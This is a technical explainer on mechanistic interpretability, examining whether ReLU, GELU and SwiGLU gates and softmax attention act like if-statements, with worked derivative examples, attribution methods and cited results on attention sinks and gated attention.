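At x = −1, freezing the GELU gate gives even the wrong sign for the change in output. If x rises to −0.9, an analyst with a frozen gate predicts that the output will rise by about 0.016, but it falls by about 0.007. A small increase in x makes x less negative, which pushes the output up, but it also opens the gate wider, which lets through more of a negative number and pushes the output down. Below about x = −0.75, the second effect is larger.

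Some neurons in language models operate in this range. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 study of small models, describes a neuron that responds to speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced" in a collection of simple stories. The neuron's total before GELU averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. At that average, the frozen gate gives a slope of 0.023 but the true slope is −0.085, so freezing the gate gets the direction of the neuron's response wrong on a typical word.

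The wrong sign matters less than it might seem, because GELU's output changes little while the neuron is mostly shut. It changes by only about 0.11 as x goes from −2 to −1, compared with about 1.04 as x goes from 2 to 3. The gate term has the same magnitude at x = 1 as at x = −1, but GELU is more than ten times as steep at x = 1. An analyst who freezes the gate there gets the sign right but underestimates the slope by 22 percent.

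Restoring the gate term doesn't fix the selection example. With GELU in place of ReLU and c = 1, the true slope predicts that removing c will lower the output by about 10.1, and the frozen gate predicts about 10.0, but the actual drop is still about 3. Both predictions fail because they extend the slope at one point across a change that closes the gate.

### How much the gates carry

These errors would be harmless if gates rarely affected anything important. Several groups have tried to measure how much of a network's behaviour depends on its activation pattern and how much on the values that pass through the gates.

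Lakshminarayanan and Singh broke a ReLU network down into paths, each running from one input through one neuron per layer to the output. A path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it if every gate on the path is open, and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these contributions. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the part that depends on the input and the gates the "neural path feature", and the product of the weights the "neural path value".

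They then took the gates from a trained network, fixed how those gates depend on the input, and trained new weights from scratch with the gates in place. For comparison, they did the same with the effectively random gates of an untrained network. The networks classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and were trained with two standard algorithms, Adam and SGD. Some networks used pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before classification, and others did not.

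| Network and training | Accuracy with random gates | Accuracy with learned gates | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pooling, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| With pooling, SGD | 67.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| Without pooling, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Without pooling, SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the useful information. The results for networks with pooling support this, since learned gates recover at least 95 percent of the gap between random gates and an ordinary network, but in the last row learned gates recover about half. Random gates also do far better than the 10 percent expected from guessing, so a network can learn a good deal by adjusting only its weights. The experiment shows that a trained activation pattern is very informative, but new weights might use that information differently from the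 old ones.

Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, compared the predictions themselves. They studied frozen-gate ReLU networks, their term for ReLU networks whose gates stay fixed while only the linear weights change. The networks had 10 to 100 hidden neurons and had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. For the frozen-gate networks, they computed the solution that, by their theory, training would approach if it went on forever, rather than training step by step.

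The frozen version was more accurate with gates taken from a trained ReLU network than with random gates, and it agreed with the original network more often. It still disagreed on a considerable share of images, and the gap widened with more neurons. A classifier fitted to the hidden neurons' actual outputs, which include magnitudes as well as gates, came closer to the original. In this small task, then, the gates captured much of the network's behaviour but clearly not all.

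### Scrambling signs and magnitudes

The most direct experiment, in *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), split each neuron's output into a sign and a magnitude and altered them separately inside trained networks. For a ReLU network, the signs are the activation pattern, counting a neuron that is off as negative. The split also works for smooth functions whose output has the same sign as their input, such as GELU, SiLU (which uses a logistic gate in place of Φ) and tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1).

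The first experiment tested whether the signs contain enough information to classify an image. A classifier using only the signs in the last hidden layer found the training images whose signs most closely matched a new image's and took a majority vote of their labels. Across 540 models, this classifier did about as well as the network itself when the network was wide and deep, but noticeably worse when it was narrow or shallow.

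In the next experiment, they flipped the signs of randomly chosen neurons in every hidden layer and left the magnitudes alone. In a second version, they replaced magnitudes with random numbers and kept the signs. They tested each of the four functions both ways in two kinds of network. In plain feedforward networks, each layer receives only the output of the previous one. In residual networks, layers add to a running total, as in a transformer. The feedforward networks classified photographs of house numbers, and the residual networks classified CIFAR-10 images.

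| Intervention | Residual networks | Feedforward networks |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 20% of signs | about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing | about 10% accuracy |
| Randomize every magnitude, keep all signs | 93–95% accuracy | loss of about 36 points with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and 2 with tanh |

Residual networks classify about as well with random magnitudes as with the correct ones. Feedforward networks lost 32 to 36 points with every activation function except tanh, so magnitudes mattered a great deal for those functions. Göring and colleagues attribute the exception to symmetry. Tanh has the same magnitude at z and −z, so keeping the sign preserves most of what it does. A ReLU outputs z when z is positive and zero when z is negative, and drawing the magnitudes for both sides from the same distribution removes that difference.

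They attribute the importance of signs to averaging. Each neuron in the last layer adds something to the score of each class. If we replace each neuron's magnitude with its average for that sign, the resulting errors are positive for some neurons and negative for others, so they partly cancel. If the errors are nearly unrelated to one another, their total grows with the square root of the number of neurons, while the part of the score that depends on signs grows in proportion to the number. With 100 times as many neurons, the signs' contribution would be 100 times as large and the total error only 10 times. Width alone isn't enough, though, because in networks with one hidden layer the signs barely favoured the right class, which left little for extra neurons to add up.

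These interventions don't quite correspond to opening and shutting gates, least of all for ReLU. If a ReLU neuron outputs 2, shutting its gate would give 0, but flipping its sign gives −2, which no ReLU can output. If the neuron is off, flipping the sign of its 0 output changes nothing. We therefore can't infer from the collapse at 20 percent what would happen if 20 percent of the gates switched. Randomizing the magnitudes also produces outputs that a ReLU can't. The paper defines the sign of an off neuron as negative, so the neuron's usual 0 is replaced with a random negative number.

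A bigger limitation is that Göring and colleagues recorded the signs in a clean run and imposed them at every layer of the altered run. They did this because the magnitudes in one layer help determine the signs in the next, so random magnitudes would otherwise soon scramble the signs too. They acknowledge that this makes the two interventions asymmetric. But their first experiment had already shown that the last layer's signs are almost enough to classify an image, so imposing those signs from a clean run gives the network most of the information needed to classify it, whatever happens in the earlier layers.

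The result therefore concerns what the network needs once the pattern is known. It doesn't explain how the network arrived at the pattern, which depends partly on the magnitudes. An explanation with frozen gates has the same gap. It takes the pattern as given and explains the quantities that flow through it, although in these classifiers most of the information about the class was in the pattern.

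Another experiment makes it less likely that the informative signs are only a by-product. Göring and colleagues trained feedforward networks with a penalty for giving similar gate patterns to images of the same class. With SiLU, accuracy on the training images still reached 97 percent, but accuracy on new images fell from roughly 80 percent to about 40. They acknowledge that the penalty may have changed other properties of the networks. All their networks were small image classifiers, and they leave language models to future work. They also left attention weights out of the sign code because these are never negative.

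### What a ReLU can use as its condition

In an `if` statement, a programmer can choose the test and the resulting value independently, but a ReLU neuron uses the same weights to determine whether it is active and what it outputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) identifies what this constraint rules out in a network with a single hidden layer. The network receives an item and a context and has to list the item's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one.

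Suppose a neuron's total is a number for the item (a₁ or a₂) plus a number for the context (b₁ or b₂). No choice of weights can make the neuron on for item 1 in context 1 and item 2 in context 2, but off for the other two pairings. That would require a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ to be positive, and a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁ to be zero or negative. But each pair of totals adds up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, which can't be both positive and not positive.

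A neuron that responds to an item in every context would send the same kind of output in each one, so it doesn't help with properties that depend on context. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a single layer can solve this task with only two kinds of gate: those that depend on the context alone and those that open for exactly one combination of item and context.

In the networks trained with three contexts, one group of neurons was on for every input, and each of three other groups was on in two of the three contexts. No neuron was specific to a single context, whereas a programmer would have given each context its own block of neurons. Each group also produced output for properties that didn't belong to the current context, and the other groups cancelled those errors. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent group was on in all but one. Jarvis and colleagues show that training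 produces this arrangement because it learns fastest.

The task is tiny and artificial, but the finding is a reason not to read each gate as a line of code. The network as a whole behaved as though it contained the rule "if the context is 2, list these properties", but none of its gates tested for context 2. An analyst looking for the responsible gate would find several groups of open gates whose contributions can be interpreted only together.

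A second hidden layer removes the restriction, because its neurons can gate on combinations that the first layer computes. When Jarvis and colleagues added one, every neuron in the first layer stayed on for every input, so that layer was purely linear. The second layer did the gating, much as before.

### ReLU and GELU on the four tests

ReLU and GELU both scale a quantity, so they meet the minimum condition for calling a gate a branch. ReLU's gate looks more like a branch because it has exactly two values, while GELU's is close to two-valued only when its input is far from zero. But a ReLU that has just opened passes almost nothing, so near the threshold its output is almost the same whether the gate is on or off.

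To count as a condition, a gate must also be on for some inputs and off for others. In feedforward networks with layers of 512 neurons or more, Göring and colleagues found that most neurons were effectively always on or always off. Jarvis and colleagues' networks also had a group of neurons that was on for every input. Freezing such a neuron's gate doesn't change its output as long as the inputs are of the usual kind.

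Neither function makes alternatives exclude each other. Each neuron has its own threshold, and any number of them can be on together, apart from the combinations that the weights make impossible. A network can build an exclusive choice out of two neurons, however. If v and w both lie between 0 and 10, then

y = ReLU(v + 10c − 10) + ReLU(w − 10c)

equals v when c is 1 and w when c is 0, which is a complete `if` with an `else`. With v = 3, w = 2 and c = 1, the local formula predicts that removing c will reduce y by 10. In fact y falls by 1, from 3 to 2, because the second neuron opens as the first one shuts. The exclusion comes entirely from the weights, so an analyst can find it only by examining both neurons together.

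Both functions fail the remaining test, as does every gate in a dense network, because the machine doesn't skip the side it didn't select. The network still computes the total for a neuron that is off, and an analyst can read from it how far the gate is from opening. In the selection example with c = 0, the total is −7, so the combined input must rise by more than 7 before the neuron outputs anything. The local slope is zero and doesn't show that distance.

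## In a gated MLP, which factor is the condition?

Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed with separate weights. For an input vector x, a neuron computes

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

activation = SiLU(g) × u

The dot means multiplying each entry of x by its weight and adding up the results. SiLU(g) is g × σ(g), where σ is the logistic function. Here g is the gate input, SiLU(g) is the gate, and u is the up value. As in any MLP, a final table of weights, here W_down, converts the activations into the layer's output:

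output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This design is called SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU as one of several variants of the gated linear unit (GLU), an earlier layer whose gate was σ(g). Shazeer trained transformers with each variant to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have an extra weight matrix, so Shazeer gave them 2,048 neurons instead of 3,072 to keep model size and computation equal. The table shows log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error on new text.

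| Layer | Activation of one neuron | Log-perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU, not gated | SiLU(g) | 1.683 |
| ReLU, not gated | ReLU(g) | 1.677 |
| GLU | σ(g) × u | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g × u | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g) × u | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g) × u | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(g) × u | 1.633 |

Layers that look more like branches did not do better. GLU's gate most resembles a condition because it always lies between 0 and 1, but GLU improved least among the gated layers. The bilinear layer has no threshold, yet achieved about 70 percent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. These figures come from one full training run per layer, but shorter, repeated runs ranked the gated layers in the same order. Shazeer offered no explanation for the layers' success, which he attributed to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical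 reasons as poorly understood.

### A condition with its own weights

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can take its condition from one direction in the residual stream and its data from another, which makes it look more like an `if` statement.

A gated neuron can implement the instruction "pass v if c", where c is 0 or 1, for any number v, including negative ones. The neuron SiLU(10c) × v / 10 outputs almost exactly v when c is 1, and 0 when c is 0. The ReLU version worked only for v between 0 and 10.

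The derivative also describes the condition's effect better than it did in the ReLU version. With v = 3 and c = 1, the slope correctly predicts that removing c will lower the output by 3. The ReLU version predicted a drop of 10. Starting from c = 0, the slope predicts that adding c will raise the output by 1.5, half the real increase of 3. Freezing the gate made no difference to a ReLU's slope, but here an analyst who freezes it predicts that c has no effect in either case.

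This improvement depends on how negative the gate input is when the gate is closed. The neuron SiLU(20c − 10) × v / 10 has nearly the same outputs, but its gate input is −10 when c is 0, and SiLU is almost flat there. Estimates from the slope are now no change for adding c and a drop of 6 for removing it. Separate weights therefore don't prevent errors caused by saturation.

### The gate also carries data

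In *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026) rewrite common activation functions as soft choices between straight lines. SiLU becomes a choice between x and 0, with σ(x) as the weight on x. The logistic function becomes a choice between the constants 1 and 0, and tanh between 1 and −1. They distinguish functions that carry their input forward, such as ReLU, SiLU and GELU, from functions that use it only as a gating signal, such as the logistic function and tanh.

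By this distinction, GLU's gate input is only a signal, while SwiGLU's is a signal and data at once. Writing out SiLU makes this visible:

activation = σ(g) × g × u

Only σ(g) resembles a condition. But the rewriting is algebra and doesn't show that a network uses these functions to make choices. The formula describes tanh as a choice between 1 and −1 even around zero, where tanh is nearly a straight line.

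Because SiLU has no upper limit, the gate scales as well as selects. When g rises from 2 to 4, σ(g) rises by only 11 percent, from 0.88 to 0.98, but SiLU(g) more than doubles, from 1.76 to 3.93.

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, found that small trained models rely on the gate's positive side. In models with 30 million parameters, the 5 percent of gate inputs above about 0.88 accounted for 55 percent of the summed squares of the activations. Capping the positive side after training raised the prediction error from 3.55 to about 3.68, and removing it raised the error to about 4.51.

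But models trained from the start with a gate that peaks and then falls towards zero came within about 0.1 percent of SwiGLU. Ge and colleagues conclude that a model adapts to the gate it is trained with. Their replacement gate goes negative for negative inputs, so this result doesn't show that a gate between 0 and 1 would do as well.

The up value can be negative too. When the gate is positive, the up value's sign determines whether the neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream or subtracts it. That fits an `if` statement well enough, since a program can also pass on a negative number. SiLU's negative values fit less well. If g is −1 and u is 3, the activation is about −0.81, so a slightly negative g reverses the output's sign, whereas an `if` statement whose test fails doesn't write the opposite value.

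At high activations the two factors become interchangeable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that SiLU(g) is then close to g, so the activation is close to g × u. A product can be rewritten as a difference of two squares:

g × u = ¼ (u + g)² − ¼ (u − g)²

The neuron's strongest positive activations therefore occur when x lies along w_up + w_gate, and its strongest negative ones when x lies along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. Swapping the factors makes no practical difference when both are large and positive, since SiLU(20) × 30 and SiLU(30) × 20 are both about 600. At smaller positive values the difference is modest, with SiLU(2) × 3 equal to 5.28 and SiLU(3) × 2 equal to 5.72.

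They also examined transcoders, which are sparse, more readable substitutes trained to reproduce what an MLP layer computes. In the later layers of Gemma models, features that closely matched both one of these combined directions and the neuron's output direction accounted for 58 to 83 percent of feature activations. However, a transcoder feature has only one input direction, so it couldn't have represented the gate and up values separately.

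### Products without a threshold

A bilinear neuron omits SiLU and outputs g × u. Suppose g is one input, x₁, and u is another, x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 then raises the output by 3 if x₂ is 3 and lowers it by 3 if x₂ is −3. The effect of one input depends on the other, although the neuron has no threshold and never saturates.

Sharkey (2023) proposed bilinear layers in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* because they are easier to analyse mathematically. Multiplying out g × u gives a coefficient for every pair of inputs, so an analyst can read the interactions from the weights without running the model. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) did this for a six-layer language model trained on simple stories in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

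Pearce and colleagues found a feature in the output of an MLP layer that responds to negations such as "not" and "never" and favours positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its largest interactions pair input features for negation with input features that favour negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, but together they activate the output feature, which shifts the prediction from a negative word to a positive one. The researchers compare this to an AND gate and acknowledge that they cherry-picked the example.

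This works as an AND because the input features are never negative. If they could be, two absent conditions could look like two present ones, since −2 × −3 equals 2 × 3. The gate also turns a bilinear neuron off only at g = 0. Elsewhere the neuron passes a scaled u, with its sign flipped if g is negative. SiLU adds a range of gate inputs over which the neuron stays off, but the model's performance depends on that range only slightly. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched SwiGLU's prediction error for the same training time and did marginally worse for the same amount of data.

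### Dividing the credit for a product

Consider a SwiGLU neuron with g = 2 and u = 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.28.

Gradient times input, a common attribution method, multiplies each factor by the slope of the output with respect to that factor. Here the gate is 1.76 and the up value is 3. The slope for each factor is the other factor's value, so both receive an attribution of 1.76 × 3 = 5.28.

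| Method | Credit to the gate | Credit to the up value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Gradient times input | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Half each | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

Gradient times input assigns credit that adds up to twice the output, because the product is proportional to each of its two factors. If the gate and the up value each grow by 1 percent, the activation grows by about 2 percent. The gradients are correct, but multiplying them by the factors doesn't give shares that add up to the output. The error compounds across layers, so on a path through ten gated MLPs, the doubling alone would inflate the credit by a factor of 1,024.

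Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) methods pass credit backwards from the output, keeping the total the same at every layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two LRP rules for products. The "signal-take-all" rule treats the gate as a constant and gives all the credit to the other factor, while the uniform rule gives half to each. Both rules keep the total at 5.28.

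*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses the half rule for Mamba, a type of sequence model that also multiplies by gates. It treats half of the product as a constant, which halves both slopes. The paper chose this over freezing one factor because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient, and it also did better in the paper's tests. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to patching, which estimates how a component affects the output by swapping in its activation from another input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

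These methods still freeze σ(g) inside SiLU, so they treat the most condition-like part of the neuron as a constant even though they give the gate half the credit. Without this step, gradient times input would give the gate input g a credit of 6.54, because SiLU's slope at g = 2 is 1.09. Freezing σ(g) replaces that slope with the ratio SiLU(2)/2, which is 0.88, and lowers the credit to 5.28. The half rule then reduces it to 2.64.

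Equal shares are a reasonable convention, but they don't measure which factor mattered more. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole 5.28, and then setting the other to zero removes nothing more, so averaging over the two orders gives each factor 2.64. A comparison with another input can give a different answer. If that input has g = 2 and u = 0, the entire difference comes from the up value, and freezing the gate assigns the credit correctly. If it has g = 0 and u = 3, the entire difference comes from the gate, and freezing the gate assigns all the credit to the wrong factor.

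### What gated neurons do in trained models

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weights of MLP neurons in 12 language models, ten with SwiGLU and two with GEGLU. For most neurons, w_gate and w_up were nearly at right angles, so the gate and the up value depended on different directions in the residual stream. We would expect this if one were a condition and the other were data.

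Among neurons that wrote to a direction they also read from, the most common type, which Gerstner and Schütze call "conditional enrichment", also fits this description. Suppose w_gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb, while w_up and the output direction both represent "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens any existing evidence for or against "review". In Llama 3.2 3B, at least a fifth of all neurons were of this type, by a fairly loose similarity threshold.

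Two directions at right angles can still represent the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1), on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Gerstner and Schütze use the term "double checking" for detecting one concept with two such directions, and suggest that it makes detection more precise. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when its gate and up values are both evidence that "well" is likely, as after "Oh". The neuron multiplies these two pieces of evidence, and neither is the condition for the other.

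Another OLMo neuron behaves more like a branch. Its gate opens when the model does not yet expect the word "when". The neuron then promotes "when" if time-related words are likely and suppresses it further otherwise. The gate determines whether the neuron acts, and the up value determines the direction and strength of its effect.

A third neuron depends on SiLU's negative values. It usually suppresses "again", but when "again" is already weakly expected, its gate is slightly negative and the neuron promotes the word. An analyst who treated SiLU as a ReLU would predict no output in that case.

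Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons partly because they expected them to be interpretable, and all of them are in the last few layers. Other gates are harder to summarize. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate weights of one neuron in Gemma 2 2B into components, including ones for time expressions, negation and code for graphical interfaces. Sentences written to match each component raised the neuron's peak activation. Since the gate input is a sum, evidence for any of these can help to open the gate, and a label that named only one condition would omit the others.

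### When to say "if" and when to say "product"

The same neuron can behave like an `if` on one set of texts and like a product on another, depending on which gate inputs occur. If g is always near −8 or near 2, SiLU(g) is either almost 0 or about 1.76. The gate then has two settings, and "if the condition holds, pass 1.76 times u" is a fair description as long as u varies separately from g.

If g ranges from 1 to 6, the gate is always open, but SiLU(g) grows about eightfold, from 0.73 to 5.99. "Product" is the better description here because knowing only that the gate is open does little to predict the output. It is also better when both factors respond to the same concept, as in double checking, and at high activations, where swapping the factors would hardly change the result. In these cases, an analyst who freezes SiLU(g) as "the condition" discards one of two factors that carry the same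 kind of information.

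## Does softmax competition act as a branch between positions?

An attention head chooses among positions in the text, so it resembles a `switch` statement, the multi-way version of `if`. The scores set each position's share, and the values are what the head passes on. When a head reads from only two positions, softmax reduces to a logistic function of the difference between their scores, and the head's output o is

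o = p × v₁ + (1 − p) × v₂, where p = σ(s₁ − s₂)

This is the formula for an if-converted branch, except that p can take any value between 0 and 1.

How close p comes to 0 or 1 depends on the gap between the scores. Dividing every score by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax widens or narrows that gap. The earlier example had values of 5 and −5 and scores of 2 and 0:

| Temperature | Weights | Output |
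|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 and almost 0 | 5.0 |

At a high temperature T the head averages the values, and at a low one it copies the value at the highest-scoring position, unless two positions tie. A model can learn to make sharp choices without changing T, because doubling every query vector doubles every score, which has the same effect as halving T.

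### How the output responds to values and scores

With any number of positions, the output is o = Σ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ is the weight on position j and Σ means adding up over positions. For small changes,

do = Σ aⱼ dvⱼ + Σ vⱼ daⱼ

A higher score for one position raises that position's weight, but it also raises the denominator that all the weights share. Working this out gives

daⱼ = aⱼ × (dsⱼ − d̄), where d̄ = Σ aₖ dsₖ

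so a weight grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average rise, d̄. Putting this into the previous line and collecting terms gives

do = Σ aⱼ dvⱼ + Σ aⱼ (vⱼ − o) dsⱼ

The first sum is the value term and the second is the gate term. Freezing the attention pattern leaves only the value term. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (Hankemeier and Schilling, 2026) makes the same split for a traffic-forecasting model and calls the two parts the "value path" and the "weight path".

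Because of the factor (vⱼ − o), a score affects the output only to the extent that its position's value differs from the head's current output. In the example at temperature 1, raising the first score by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.88 × (5 − 3.8) × 0.1, or roughly 0.1. Raising the second score by the same amount lowers the output by roughly 0.1, and raising both leaves it unchanged. If both values were 5, neither score would affect the output. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) shows that training follows the same rule, raising the scores of positions whose values reduce the prediction error by more than the weighted average and lowering the others.

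The gate term is close to zero when one position takes nearly all the weight, because o then almost equals that position's value and every other weight is close to zero. *Echo* (2026) proves this for the derivative with respect to the query. With scores of 10 and 0 in the example, raising the first score by one point would raise the output by less than 0.001, but swapping the two scores would move the output from 5 to −5. The derivative of a saturated head therefore contains little information about the condition that determined which position got the weight.

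### Losing positions are part of the condition

A position with a tiny weight contributes almost nothing through its value, but its score still affects every other position's weight through the shared denominator. Suppose one position scores 5 and all the others score 0. With 10 others, the high-scoring position gets 94 percent of the weight. With 1,000 others, it gets only 13 percent, even though each of the others gets less than 0.1 percent. Adding low-scoring positions to a head's input can therefore spread out weight that was concentrated on one position, whereas adding unrelated cases to a `switch` statement doesn't change which case runs.

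A full account of the condition would therefore include every score and the position that the head is updating. That position's query enters every score, while the key at any other position enters only one. Changing the word at the position being updated can therefore redistribute all the weight, even if every value stays the same.

### The default case

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 4 and 3 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of −3 and −4, even if the second pair means neither position is relevant. The weights always add up to 1, so giving every position a low score doesn't turn the head off.

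Trained models usually put the surplus weight on the first token, which is often a marker that opens every text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that about 80 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. The first token's value is typically small, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This corresponds to an `else` that leaves the variable unchanged.

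Barbero and colleagues argue that the default is useful because it limits how much positions mix. Their bound on mixing treats the attention weights as constants, but in their experiment the weights can change. They replaced one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" with "best", and ran Gemma 7B with and without the opening marker. Without the marker, attention spread more evenly, and the replacement altered the representations of other tokens much more.

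### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention can solve one simple task only by forming a sink, so for that task the sink is not merely an artifact of training.

Each sequence in the task starts with a fixed first token. One later token, at a random position, carries a trigger mark. Every token except the first contains random numbers, called its content. At the trigger, the model must output the mean content of all tokens from the second through the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. For example, if the trigger is the fourth token, the correct output is zero at the first three positions, the mean content of tokens 2 to 4 at the fourth, and zero after that.

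The theorem covers a single softmax attention layer with one head, and measures error as the worst case over all inputs and positions. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model with an error of at most η has probability at least 1 − δ of putting at least 1 − ε of its attention weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. So as the error approaches zero, the weight on the first token at these positions must approach 1.

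The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a model has a tiny error but, at some non-trigger position, gives an ordinary token a noticeable share of the weight. The output there must be almost zero. Several contributions might cancel, but Ran-Milo rules this out by considering shorter sequences, where the output must also be near zero and where removing other tokens can only increase the weight on those that remain. The token's own value must therefore be almost zero.
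2. This has to hold for a whole range of random tokens. The range contains two tokens, z and z′, that differ clearly in one content number and both have values near zero.
3. Place each of them between the first token and a trigger t. The correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ by half the difference between z and z′.
4. The model can't produce this difference. Both z and z′ contribute almost nothing. So does the first token, which reads only from itself and must output zero there. That leaves the trigger, whose contribution is always a multiple of one fixed vector. Replacing z with z′ can change the multiple but not the direction, and Ran-Milo chooses the content number so that the required difference points elsewhere.

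The conflict arises because a token has the same value for every position that reads it. An ordinary token would need a value of zero for most positions and an informative value for the trigger. The first token has no content that the trigger needs, so its value can be zero for every position.

For models with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, at least one layer puts nearly all its weight on the first token at one or more non-trigger positions. Ran-Milo also trained such models, with several heads and residual connections, on sequences of 16 tokens. With two layers of two heads each, every head developed a sink. With four layers of four heads each, some heads had clear sinks, but at least one in the same network gave the first token almost no attention.

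Ran-Milo then replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions after the first. These weights don't have to add up to 1. The query can detect the trigger mark, and the keys can detect any token other than the first. At the trigger, the scores for all tokens after the first are equal and positive, so the output is the mean. Elsewhere every score is zero, so the output is zero. This construction solves the task exactly with no weight on the first token, and trained ReLU models had no sinks either. The need for a sink therefore comes from combining the task with weights that must add up to 1.

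The theorem's main weakness is that the task is artificial. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) object in particular to the assumption that any pair of tokens found later in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3, and they prove a related result without it. If the first token's value is zero and the other tokens meet certain geometric conditions, a head that copies earlier tokens can produce a zero output only by attending to the first token. The geometric conditions held in the trained language models they checked.

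Súkeník and colleagues also describe how a head can partly switch off by having a position attend to itself. The head then moves no information between positions, but it still writes an output. In Gemma 7B, 9.5 percent of heads put at least 40 percent of their attention on the position they were updating, compared with 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Heads that switch on and off

The trigger task resembles what some heads do in trained language models. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In the text they plotted, the apostrophe had the largest value vector and the marker had the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and a negligible one otherwise. They call this an implementation of an "if-else" statement. They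 add that such sharp behaviour will eventually fade as texts get longer, as we would expect, because every additional position adds to the softmax denominator.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes an attention head whose behavior depends on the type of text. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attends to various positions in computer code from GitHub, but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting the head's output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on code but hardly affected them on Wikipedia articles. Guo and colleagues therefore call the head active on code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. They chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to describe, and they note that other heads may have subtler conditions.

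They also explain how training could produce the default. Once a token has a small value, a head can reduce unwanted output by attending to it more. The extra attention makes any remaining value more harmful, so training shrinks that value further. But the details differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to an interaction between a learned constant in the queries, the first MLP layer's processing of position, and the key weights, but models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks.

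A head with an attention sink can still be active, because the position that receives most of the attention can have a large value. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that some sinks in vision transformers had values near zero, while others broadcast the same sizeable update to many positions. Replacing the near-zero values with zero made little difference to the final representations, but preventing positions from attending to those sinks disrupted the representations. Tracing only values would therefore attribute almost no effect to these sinks, even though it matters a great deal that they keep weight away from other positions.

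### Adding an explicit gate

If sinks exist because heads have no off switch, adding one should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a logistic gate computed from the position being updated:

gated output = σ(w · x) × Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Here x is the normalized residual stream at that position and w is a set of learned weights. Qiu and colleagues compared several designs in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. In the best version, each entry in the head's output vector has its own gate.

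| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One per entry of each head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% |
| Computed from the position being read | 0.22 | 29.7% |
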